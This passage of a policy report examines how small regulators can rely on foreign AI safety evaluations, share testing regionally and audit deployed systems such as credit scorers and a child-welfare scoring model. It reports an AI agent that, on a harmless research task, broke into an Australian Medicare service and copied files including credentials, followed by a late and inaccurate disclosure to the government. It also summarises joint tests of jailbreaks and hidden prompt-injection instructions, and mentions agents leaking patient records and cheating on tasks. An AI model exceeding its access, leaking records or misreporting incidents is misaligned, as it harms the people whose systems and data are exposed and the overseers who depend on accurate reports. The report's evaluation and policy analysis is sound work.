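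*Trust Beyond Borders* questions whether regulators in poorer countries can still decide independently when a lack of resources pushes them to rely on a few trusted agencies. An authority's right to refuse is of little use if none of its staff could explain a refusal. A small authority can reduce this risk by recording, for each decision, what it checked itself and which questions the foreign report left open.

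### What is different about AI

A drug company can't sell a medicine in Europe without an assessment, so the European Medicines Agency can insist that it supply missing data. AI developers rarely face such a demand. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU in their sample that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most AI safety institutes depend on developers for access, so a model may have no bad reports only because no one has evaluated it.

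It is also harder to show that two AI products are the same. A useful declaration would have to name the model version, its safety filters, the tools it can use and any instructions the supplier has added. If a supplier trains the model further on local loan records, the product is like a medicine from an unapproved factory, and the foreign results may no longer apply to it.

Under WHO's procedure, a company has 30 days to tell the small authorities about a change that the large authority has approved. This works because the large authority examines the change first. An AI developer can usually update a model overnight without anyone's approval. If it did so every month, a notice sent 30 days after an update would arrive just as the next version came out.

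Reports on medicines and on AI models can both contain trade secrets, but a report on a model's dangerous abilities could also help an attacker, so an institute has good reason to withhold parts of it. If a regulator relies on the report, its decision becomes harder to defend in court. If the invented country's central bank stopped a lender from using an AI agent because of a confidential British test, the lender would ask to see the test, and a judge could hardly defer to findings that nobody was allowed to show the court.

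The regulator also needs a legal basis for using foreign evaluations. *From benchmarking to global leadership*, on Singapore's medicines authority, argues that reliance on foreign assessments lasts only where national law and procedures permit it. The invented country's law could let regulators give weight to a foreign evaluation, provided they publish their own reasons. That would avoid most of the constitutional problems with automatically copying foreign designations, because a local official would still make each decision.

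### Which results transfer

Whether a foreign result is useful depends largely on what the testers measured. As Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in another country because the institutions and people around it are different.

Dias explains in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that a widely used test of bias in language models covers race, religion, gender and several other characteristics, but not caste. Evaluators adapting it for India had to go through the questions by hand, have people check that they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and develop new measures before they could test a model.

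| Property | Does a foreign result transfer? | Evidence | What to check locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making weapons | Mostly, if the version and safeguards are the same | Systems inherit dangerous abilities from the model beneath them, as Schwab and colleagues explain | Which version is on sale |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | A finding of danger does, but a reassuring one may not | AISI reported in March 2026 that tests with little computing underestimate this ability | How much computing the testers allowed |
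| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Partly, because they depend on the agent's tools and permissions | Schwab and colleagues cite 19 such events in ten AISI test runs, published in July 2026 | Which local networks and records the agent can reach |
| Recognising hateful language | No | Tests designed in the West can miss coded words used elsewhere, according to Dias | Local slang and coded insults |
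| Accuracy in a local language | No | Orembo cites a 2026 report by a scientific panel on machines that translated antibiotics as insecticides | Real tasks, marked by fluent speakers |
| Fit with local records | No | Orembo describes credit scorers that shut out informal workers | Results on past local cases |
| Effects on local groups | No | The standard bias test leaves out caste, as Dias notes | Error rates for each group |

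The evidence on language and local groups consists mostly of examples, which show that these failures happen but not how often. Given these examples, a good result in English can't be assumed to hold in another language. Some governments have begun to test models jointly in several languages, but these tests may well leave out languages with few speakers.

A foreign finding that a model can do something dangerous is more likely to hold locally than a finding that it can't. If testers in London got a chatbot to give hacking advice, somebody in the invented country could probably do the same with the same version. If the London testers failed, somebody with more time, more computing power or another language might still succeed. The office can therefore act on an alarming foreign report more readily than it can rely on a reassuring one.

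### Evidence a small regulator can get today

Reports from AI safety institutes are usually the best public evidence on dangerous abilities. A good report shows what skilled testers could get a specific version of a model to do, with certain tools, before a certain date. It isn't an approval, so a supplier who tells a hospital that a model has "passed" a government test should have to produce the report and point to the passage that supports the claim.

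A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its tests, known weaknesses and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests and writes up the results, so the card is weak evidence that the model is safe but much better evidence of what the developer knew. If the card lists mistakes in medical advice as a known weakness, a company that supplies the model to a clinic can't easily claim that those mistakes were unforeseeable. An official can also compare the cards for two versions of a model to see which tests the developer dropped.

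The EU's documentation is harder to get from outside. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to give information to firms that build products on those models. This documentation shows that a developer has made its claims to an authority that can check them, though the authority may not have done so. Less documentation is available for high-risk systems such as credit scorers, because legislators postponed the duties that cover them. Once those duties apply, providers will still do their own conformity assessments for most of the listed uses, so a foreign regulator should ask who did an assessment before giving it any weight.

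Public trackers run the same tests on many models. The security start-up Gray Swan launched one in December 2026 that compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks. It can help a ministry choose between two models, or notice that a new version behaves worse than the old one. Its results show only how the models behaved in the tracker's own scenarios, so an agent that seldom cheats there could still misread the forms a benefits office receives.

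Suppliers may also offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certifier checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The certificate doesn't establish how any particular system behaves, so a certified lender can still use a credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects more women than men.

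The ISO certificate's nearest counterpart in medicine is probably the certificate that a factory follows good manufacturing practice. Drug regulators often ask for that certificate, but they also want evidence about the medicine itself. An AI regulator should treat the ISO certificate the same way and check its stated scope, since it may cover only one office or product line.

### What Australia was told, and when

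None of these documents would have warned Australia about the AI agent that broke into one of its government websites in June 2026. OpenAI used the experimental model only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

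According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, copied internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

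Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. By 12 August, OpenAI had documented it internally during a review of old test runs, but it didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had documented it.

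OpenAI reported the breach to an email address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute didn't hear about the breach for nine days.

The email was also unreliable. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials (the passwords or keys that let people into a system), but the later statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that trusted the email might not have changed its passwords.

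OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government's own procedures, which the government had tested against malicious attacks but which weren't designed to recognise this new kind of incident. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline.

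In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI has also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force. A poorer country with a smaller market might not get the same attention or have a security team able to confirm such a breach in a few days.

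### Minimum terms for a relying state

A state that wants to rely on foreign evaluations should ask for a few written promises. The invented country could put these terms to any developer whose models its banks, hospitals or ministries use. The deadlines are suggestions.

1. *Reports.* The developer gives the regulator the full evaluation report on each model it sells in the country. If some details would help attackers, it may remove them, but the report must still give the version tested, the languages, the tools and computing allowed, whether safeguards were on, and any unresolved concerns. The regulator keeps the report confidential but may show it to a judge.
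2. *Incidents.* The developer tells a named contact within 72 hours of learning that one of its models, released or not, has entered a system in the country without permission or caused serious harm there. It corrects the notice as soon as it learns more, and sends a full account within 30 days.
3. *Changes.* The developer gives 30 days' notice before it replaces a model, weakens a safeguard or withdraws a version from sale. It may make an urgent security fix at once if it gives notice the same day. It also passes on any restriction that another government places on the model.

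The state should also ask the institute that did the testing to confirm, on request, that a report is genuine and complete. Drug regulators can already ask this of each other under WHO's procedure, and answering takes the larger body very little time.

Under a 72-hour reporting rule, Australia would have learned of the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. Only closer monitoring of OpenAI's own tests could have done that, and OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring.

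The invented country also needs someone to read the notices developers send. It should give developers one address and one telephone number, name a deputy for when the main contact is away, and agree beforehand whom the contact will call.

Relying on foreign evaluations will save a modest amount of time. Suppose ten of the country's 30 priority systems run on four frontier models. The technical specialist spends six hours reading the foreign evaluations of each model, or 24 hours in total. This shortens the technical half of each of the ten reviews from 40 hours to 28, for a net saving of 96 hours. But if developers send six change notices a year for each model, and each notice takes two hours to assess, the saving falls to 48 hours, enough for the technical half of one more review. Local audits still take most of the time. The larger benefit is that the office learns about dangers it could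 not have tested for itself.

A large developer may refuse to sign anything with a country of 15 million people. The country could still get some of the same information by adapting WHO's procedure, which requires the company that wants to sell the medicine to collect the documents. The central bank could likewise require lenders to get reports and change notices from their suppliers before using a model. This won't work for an incident like Australia's, because no local lender or hospital has a contract covering a developer's internal experiments. For such incidents, the country depends on a direct promise from the developer or on a reporting law in the developer's home country that also protects foreigners.

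## Sharing evaluation through regional and international bodies

A developer that ignores a letter from one country of 15 million people might answer eight such countries writing together. Neighbouring countries also often use the same products. If a lending app operates in all eight countries, their regulators can test the software once together instead of each spending weeks on it, and then each check only the results in their own country.

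### Four degrees of pooling

States can write common guidance, lend each other experts, set up a joint testing unit whose reports each regulator may use, or create a regional authority whose decisions bind them all. The table lists what each option is likely to require, though this can vary with a state's constitution.

| Degree of pooling | Agreement and national law | Who pays | Who decides | What each state still does |
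|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common guidance | A declaration, with no change to national law | Each state pays its own staff to take part | Each state, which may ignore the guidance | Everything |
| Shared pool of experts | A written agreement on pay, secrecy and conflicts of interest, and a law letting foreign experts see firms' records and testify | The state that borrows the expert | The regulator that borrows the expert | Opens cases, gets records, issues orders, defends them in court |
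| Joint testing unit | An agreement on budget, host and votes, and laws letting regulators share records and courts accept reports | All members, in fixed shares | A board chooses what to test, and each regulator decides what to do about the results | Checks local performance, issues orders, defends them in court |
| Regional authority | A treaty that members ratify, laws giving its decisions force at home, and a court for appeals | Members, companies or both | The authority | Finds systems, takes complaints, carries out orders |

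Borrowing even one expert takes some legal preparation. A statistician from a neighbouring country's central bank has no right to read a lender's files unless the host state's law grants it, and the lender will want to know whether the statistician also advises its competitors. Sending customer records to a joint unit abroad may break data protection law. The unit can avoid much of this problem by writing the test and having a national official run it on the records locally, so that only totals leave the country.

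Binding regional decisions are much harder to arrange than shared testing. A firm that loses needs a court to appeal to, and ministries have to accept that an official in another country can order their police software switched off. The EU's AI Office can enforce rules across 27 states because those states spent decades building the treaties and courts it depends on. Lower-resource states that want results within a few years would do better to set up a joint testing unit and leave decisions to national regulators. Each regulator would then gain experience relying on a body it partly controls.

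### What regional bodies have agreed so far

Most regional work on AI still consists of shared guidance. In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030. It is a plan rather than a treaty, so a member state can ignore it without breaking a legal duty.

Kenya wants to lead on AI safety in Africa. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in September that the country was working with other governments on a declaration about AI safety cooperation, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The initiative focuses particularly on protecting children. Its two named partners, Australia and Britain, are outside Africa, and a declaration would not by itself fund any testers. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Kenya's Cabinet had set up a committee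 on AI in June, whose tasks include making the country a regional leader in responsible AI. But Kenya still has no AI regulator for neighbours to work with.

Eswatini, a kingdom of just over a million people, has started with its standards authority. In October, the authority and its partner AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence (allAfrica, *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, 2026). The centre will first modernise the authority's own operations, then move on to training, services for industry and regional cooperation. A laboratory to test AI systems with African languages and data is only a proposal. Certification will depend on validated methods, qualified people and accreditation (official confirmation that a testing body is competent).

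This order is sensible because a certificate from an unproven laboratory could mislead buyers. It also means a neighbouring regulator can't plan on using the centre's test results yet. The centre could begin by testing the AI platform the authority is developing for its own certification and inspection work. Someone other than AICE Africa should review that test, since AICE Africa is responsible for technical implementation in the partnership.

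Southeast Asia has gone further in setting up a shared institution. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and later extended it to generative AI. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN (2025) adopted a declaration establishing an AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary. It will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards, but the declaration left ministers to decide how it would operate and who would fund it, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In January 2026, The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that the ministers had endorsed the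 declaration and that the secretariat would be based in Kuala Lumpur. The network can't test anything until members agree on funding and staff.

UNESCO worked with regional partners in the Caribbean on an AI policy roadmap that came out in 2021. Cai and Guan place Caribbean and Pacific island states among those that work mainly through existing regional and international institutions, and note that many small island states depend heavily on templates from these institutions. A template saves drafting time, but a small island state will struggle to apply one that assumes a regulator with 50 staff.

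An international body founded by treaty may still be unable to test or regulate AI. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation and global governance. Those aims could one day include joint testing. A government considering membership should ask whether the organisation will employ evaluators and whether members will be able to read their reports.

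Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will soon form a united bloc on AI, because their needs and resources differ too much. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as local-language data and AI in public services. They also recommend that regions recognise each other's testing tools. This would be cheaper than building a new authority, and it would let a small office reuse a test that a neighbour had already tried.

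### The international network of institutes

Governments have already shared the work of testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

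Kenya was the only African country at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). At the time, the network had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a secretariat and joint funding that could help poorer members take part. It also raised the idea of regional institutes that would each represent many countries, since it might be wasteful for every country to set up its own. A regional institute could give a group of lower-resource states a seat in the network that none of them could justify alone.

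The members ran their first joint test, a pilot, in 2024. According to Korea AISI, they tested Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The American standards agency NIST says they used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to learn how to make such tools work together.

Their second test asked whether models stay safe in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated about 700 prompts into nine languages, though some translations were only partial. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and the nine other languages. Australia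 and Japan also ran tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese. Each institute then checked the answers in one to three languages. Canada, for example, checked Cantonese and Farsi, and Kenya checked Kiswahili.

On average, human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and for Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. One Kiswahili answer contained both a promise not to reveal a secret word and the word itself.

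Translation also created problems. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was a poor test of copyright safeguards for users in Canada, where the copyright ended in 2016. A regional test would need someone from each country to check for such mistakes, even if the countries share a language.

### What the agent test found in Kiswahili

The third joint test covered AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task. The members published the results at their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Britain led the work on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

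*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fraud and leak tests used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal the user's data. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request or handled the innocent one safely. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks on phishing and impersonation and marked the results in Kiswahili.

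| Result in the fraud and leak tests | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate across languages | about 46% | about 23% |
| Pass rate in Kiswahili | 50.6% | 19.9% |
| Kiswahili tasks answered in Kiswahili | 100% | 74% |
| Harmful Kiswahili requests for sensitive information refused | 21% | 0% |

The larger model did slightly better in Kiswahili than its average across all languages, so the choice of model mattered more here than whether the language was Kiswahili. But even the larger model failed about half the Kiswahili tasks, and it sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

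These figures are only a rough guide to safety. Seah and colleagues ran each model once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The 0% figure comes from 29 tasks. An agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task, so a low pass rate partly reflects incompetence. The models are anonymous, so a hospital can't use the results to choose a supplier. The members wanted to improve their methods, and they found faults in their own tests, such as simulated tools that didn't work like the real ones.

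The most useful finding for a small office is that AI models were unreliable markers of the Kiswahili tests. The two other models that the members tried as judges disagreed with Kenya's human markers about 40% of the time across all the Kiswahili tasks. On leaks of sensitive information, they disagreed 45% of the time, while a coin toss would have produced about 50%. An office that let a model mark its Kiswahili tests would have little idea whether the agent was safe.

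The judge in the second test had seemed much better, disagreeing with people on no more than 5% of Kiswahili answers. But the tasks and models were different, and Japan's team noted that human markers in the second test could see the judge's verdicts. Some may have gone along with them. In the third test, Singapore kept the judge's verdicts off the main marking sheet.

Fluent speakers are hard to replace, but countries that share a language can share those speakers' work. Kiswahili is a national or official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and people also use it in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One good set of Kiswahili tests, with trained markers, could serve all six countries.

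A lower-resource state could manage to join such a test. Suppose the invented country's data protection office took part in one of the same size in the country's main language. Translating 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, at 20 minutes each, would take 96 hours. Marking two models' results, at ten minutes per task for each model, would take another 52. Fluent speakers could do most of these 148 hours of work, with some help from the technical specialist on the tools, which are code. A larger institute would run the models, as Singapore did.

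### Guidance and research from abroad

In July 2026, the international network completed its first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test, look at individual questions where they can, and compare automated scores with human ones on a representative sample. It also recommends weighing the number of questions and repeat runs against the budget. It is still unclear whether a version of the evaluation that uses less computing is good practice.

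The guide doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, and it mostly leaves AI agents to other guides. An office could use it to check a supplier's benchmark results, but would need more help to test a hospital alert tool. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) points to two shorter papers that come closer to providing that help. In one, France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first identify the decision their test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests. In the other, Singapore's institute covers testing whole systems rather than the models inside them.

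Researchers and civil society groups have set up a separate network. They launched it in Delhi in February 2026 as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, although speakers at the event called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists founding partners that include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab announced five projects for the first year:

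- tests of AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in an incident database
- work on government procurement
- evaluation methods, including a study of effects on jobs
- evaluations of health information systems

The health project could be especially valuable to regulators. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. A laboratory abroad might never think to test for this problem, which a nurse fluent in the language might spot in minutes.

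Independent researchers can publish such findings without a government's permission, but the network will have the most effect where a regulator or government buyer uses its work. Balaraman Ravindran, from the Madras centre, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate instead of competing. Coordination matters to small offices because the invented country's specialist can't attend every meeting.

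### Lessons from shared medicines review

A new treaty body can take years to set up, as the African Medicines Agency did. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021, after 15 states had ratified it. The agency got its first director-general in 2025, more than six years after the treaty was adopted, and national regulators still decide which medicines to approve. European and American donors promised much of the early money, which left the agency exposed to changes in their priorities.

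Caribbean states began on a smaller scale, placing a shared medicines review, the Caribbean Regulatory System, inside their existing public health agency. Its reviewers mostly assess medicines that a trusted authority has already approved, and they recommend suitable ones to member states, which make the final decision. Using an existing agency avoided the wait for a new treaty, but outside grants helped to start this work too, and it still needed lasting funds.

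AI regulators should house a shared testing unit in an existing institution, as Caribbean states did for medicines review. A regional central bank, standards body or university could employ the first testers under a simple agreement while governments negotiated anything more ambitious. The unit's tests would have to be much quicker than a medicines review to keep up with model updates.

### What a joint unit would cost

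Suppose the invented country and seven neighbours set up a ten-person testing unit. It costs US$1.2 million a year, made up of US$90,000 for each staff member and US$300,000 for computing, premises and travel. If the countries share the cost equally, each pays US$150,000, which is 5% of the invented country's US$3 million data protection budget. Two people run the unit, and the other eight each spend 1,600 hours a year testing systems, or 12,800 hours in total.

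Each country's equal share of the testing is 1,600 hours, which would double the invented country's technical capacity. But US$150,000 could instead pay for three more employees at home, who would work 4,800 hours in total. If the country could find three people able to test AI systems at that price, the unit would be worth joining only if members could reuse each other's results.

A joint unit is worthwhile only if there is a fair amount of overlap in the products the eight countries use. If 30% of the unit's testing went to products used in all eight, each member would benefit from 3,840 hours of shared work and 1,120 hours of its own, or 4,960 in total. That is slightly more than the three employees would provide, before allowing for local checks. The governments should therefore compare their lists of high-risk systems before signing an agreement. If few products appear on every list,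 a shared pool of experts would probably suit them better.

The unit would also be vulnerable to missed payments. The table shows what happens if three members stop paying.

| | All eight pay | Five pay the same fee | Five pay a higher fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per paying member | US$150,000 | US$150,000 | US$240,000 |
| Share of the invented country's regulator budget | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Unit's income | US$1.2 million | US$750,000 | US$1.2 million |
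| Staff | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Of whom testers | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Testing hours per paying member | 1,600 | 960 | 2,560 |

If the fee stays the same, the unit loses three eighths of its income but five eighths of its testers, because it must still pay for premises, computing and two people to run it. Raising the fee by 60% gives each remaining member more hours at the original cost per hour. That may be good value, but a finance ministry that approved US$150,000 could easily refuse the increase. If two more members left, the last three would each have to pay US$400,000, more than 13% of the invented country's regulator budget.

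The founding agreement can reduce this risk by requiring members to pay a year in advance and give two years' notice before leaving. If each member also put US$75,000 into a reserve at the start, the US$600,000 total would cover the three missing fees for 16 months. The unit could use that time to find new members or to shrink without dismissing half its staff at once.

A member that stops paying should lose its vote and its access to full reports, but the unit should still warn it about urgent dangers. Full reports need some protection in any case because, as Adan and colleagues point out, AI companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if the results will circulate widely. The unit could give every paying regulator its conclusions and let only a few named officials read the details that might help an attacker.

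## Testing a deployed system with a small team

A foreign institute or joint testing unit cannot fully replace a check on local records. If the invented country's central bank wants to know how a credit scorer treats local borrowers, someone has to test the scorer on the lender's past decisions.

Poorer countries have few published tests of this kind. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade, or ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. They found no complete published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms.

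The two write for Eticas, which sells audits, and Galdon Clavell heads an international association of algorithmic auditors, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Their count leaves out audits that governments kept secret, including two of Eticas's own. But even if they missed half of the published audits, there would still be fewer than forty.

Some studies of deployed systems needed no access to the system itself. LibTech India, a research group, analysed tens of millions of wage payments under a rural jobs scheme and showed how delays and rejections differed by caste. In Argentina, university researchers used the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancy to rebuild it, and found contaminated training data.

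### The steps of a modest audit

The table divides the 80 hours that the invented country allows for each review. The technical specialist has 40 of them. These hours are assumptions, and an office's first audit will probably take longer.

| Step | Who does it | Access needed | Tools | Hours (technical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish what the system decides | Case officer | Staff who use it, the manual, the contract | Standard questionnaire | 10 (0) |
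| Compare its prediction target with its stated purpose | Specialist and someone from the field | Design documents | One page setting out both definitions | 8 (4) |
| Obtain records of outcomes | Lawyer and specialist | Past scores, decisions and results | Legal order or data-sharing agreement, secure computer | 16 (6) |
| Measure errors at the operating cut-off | Specialist | The cut-off in use | Spreadsheet | 12 (12) |
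| Compare groups | Specialist | Sex, age and other group data | Spreadsheet or Aequitas, a free toolkit | 12 (12) |
| Check who is missing from the data | Specialist and case officer | Rules for choosing the training data | Census or survey figures | 8 (4) |
| Publish | Lawyer and case officer | The operator's reply | Report template | 14 (2) |

*Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022), a guide for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), recommends a team that understands the technology, the field where it is used, and ethical principles such as non-discrimination. A small office can get knowledge of the field from an outsider. For example, a nurse or a retired loan officer could spend a day on the audit, provided they had no part in building the system.

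Public bodies can secure access to the systems they buy before they need to test them. Aránguiz Villagrán advises them to write audit rights into every purchase contract, with no limit on the number of audits, and to let either the agency or an outside auditor carry them out. The contract should also require the supplier to provide technical documents and access to the source code. To get access to a private lender's system, the office has to use its legal powers.

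An office can do most of the steps without the code, though the code is useful if something goes wrong. Eticas tested a Brazilian hospital system using a file with only seven columns: sex, age, hospital department, the predicted probability of death, the cut-off, the resulting prediction and what happened to the patient. A regulator could ask a lender for much the same file. The regulator should choose which period and branches the file covers, because a lender could pick records that make its system look good.

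### What the system really predicts

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that scores children in a Latin American country, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name for confidentiality. Each month, the system gives childhood offices in pilot municipalities a list of children to prioritise. It covers 3.9 million children and uses 280 variables from seven official sources, including criminal records and the census. It suggests an alert for children in the top 5% of estimated risk.

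The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The developers had tried five possible targets and kept this target because the model could predict it best. Officials, however, described the score as the risk that the child's rights would be violated.

A child may suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of the case. A model trained on past separations picks out children who resemble the agency's earlier cases, so it may well miss those the agency has always overlooked.

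No statistical test would have revealed this problem, because the model could predict separations perfectly and still miss abuse. An official finds it by writing the system's stated purpose next to the exact definition of its target. A lender, for example, may say its credit scorer predicts who can't afford a loan, when the target is anyone who once paid a week late.

### Counting errors at the cut-off

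The child-welfare system's developers reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94. An AUC of 0.94 means that, given one randomly chosen child who was later separated and one who was not, there is a 94% chance that the model scores the separated child higher. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People can easily mistake an AUC of 0.94 for 94% accuracy.

Eticas looked instead at the cut-off that triggers alerts. About 3 children in 1,000 were later separated from their families, and the system had flagged 73% of those who were. The table applies these rates to all 3.9 million children. The resulting counts are illustrative, because Eticas measured the rates on a test sample and only some municipalities received the lists.

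| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,541 | 186,459 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,159 | 3,701,841 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

Only about 4.4% of the alerts are correct, and the system misses 3,159 children. A caseworker who sets aside an unflagged family because the model is "94% accurate" would be making a serious mistake.

A flagged child is still about fifteen times as likely as the average child to be separated later. That could justify a visit to offer help, if the visit does no harm when the alert is wrong. But an alert would be a poor basis for an investigation, because about 22 alerts are false for each correct one.

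AUC does not show this because it compares one separated child with one other child, as if there were equal numbers of both. The population has 332 other children for each separated one. An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of the other children score higher than a separated child, and 6% of 3.9 million is more than 230,000 children.

The AUC doesn't depend on how common an event is, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not strictly correct when they write that the rarity of separation inflates it. For the same reason, the AUC doesn't show what share of alerts will be right. If separation were ten times as common and the model ranked children just as well, the AUC would still be 0.94, but the share of correct alerts at the same cut-off would rise to about 32%. An auditor should therefore always ask for the four counts in the table.

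Outcome records also have gaps. A lender knows which of the people it accepted repaid, but not whether those it rejected would have. The office could compare borrowers who only just passed, or ask the lender to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. In a hospital, an alert can change the outcome, so if a nurse responds to one and saves the patient, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records.

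### Comparing groups without overreading small numbers

The developers of the child-welfare system left out whether a child was indigenous, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores. The model used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction, and scores rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Some of these differences may reflect real risk. To find out, an auditor has to know each child's group and compare error rates as well as scores. Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

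The Brazilian hospital audit is an example of such a comparison. It examined Robot Laura, a system that warns staff when a patient may be getting worse, based on vital signs from a 24-hour period. By 2021, the system had processed 8.6 million patient visits in 40 clinics and hospitals. The IDB commissioned the audit and says the developer took part voluntarily.

According to IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021), two Eticas researchers and a university adviser tested the system. They used 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil and left out seven patients under 18 because there were too few to analyse. The system raised an alert when its score passed 0.069, a cut-off based more on how many alerts staff could handle than on any medical boundary.

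| Patients | Number | Deaths | Alerts | Share of alerts followed by death | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 28 | 39% | 1 (8.3%) |
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 28 | 68% | 1 (5.0%) |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 114 | 42% | 4 (7.7%) |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 102 | 57% | 2 (3.3%) |
| Women 60 and over | 698 | 122 | 256 | 45% | 6 (4.9%) |
| Men 60 and over | 807 | 155 | 290 | 50% | 9 (5.8%) |

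Overall, the system missed 23 of 421 deaths, and about half its alerts preceded a death. This may be a reasonable balance for a warning tool, because an unnecessary check on a patient does much less harm than a missed emergency. Alerts were right more often for men (53%) than for women (44%).

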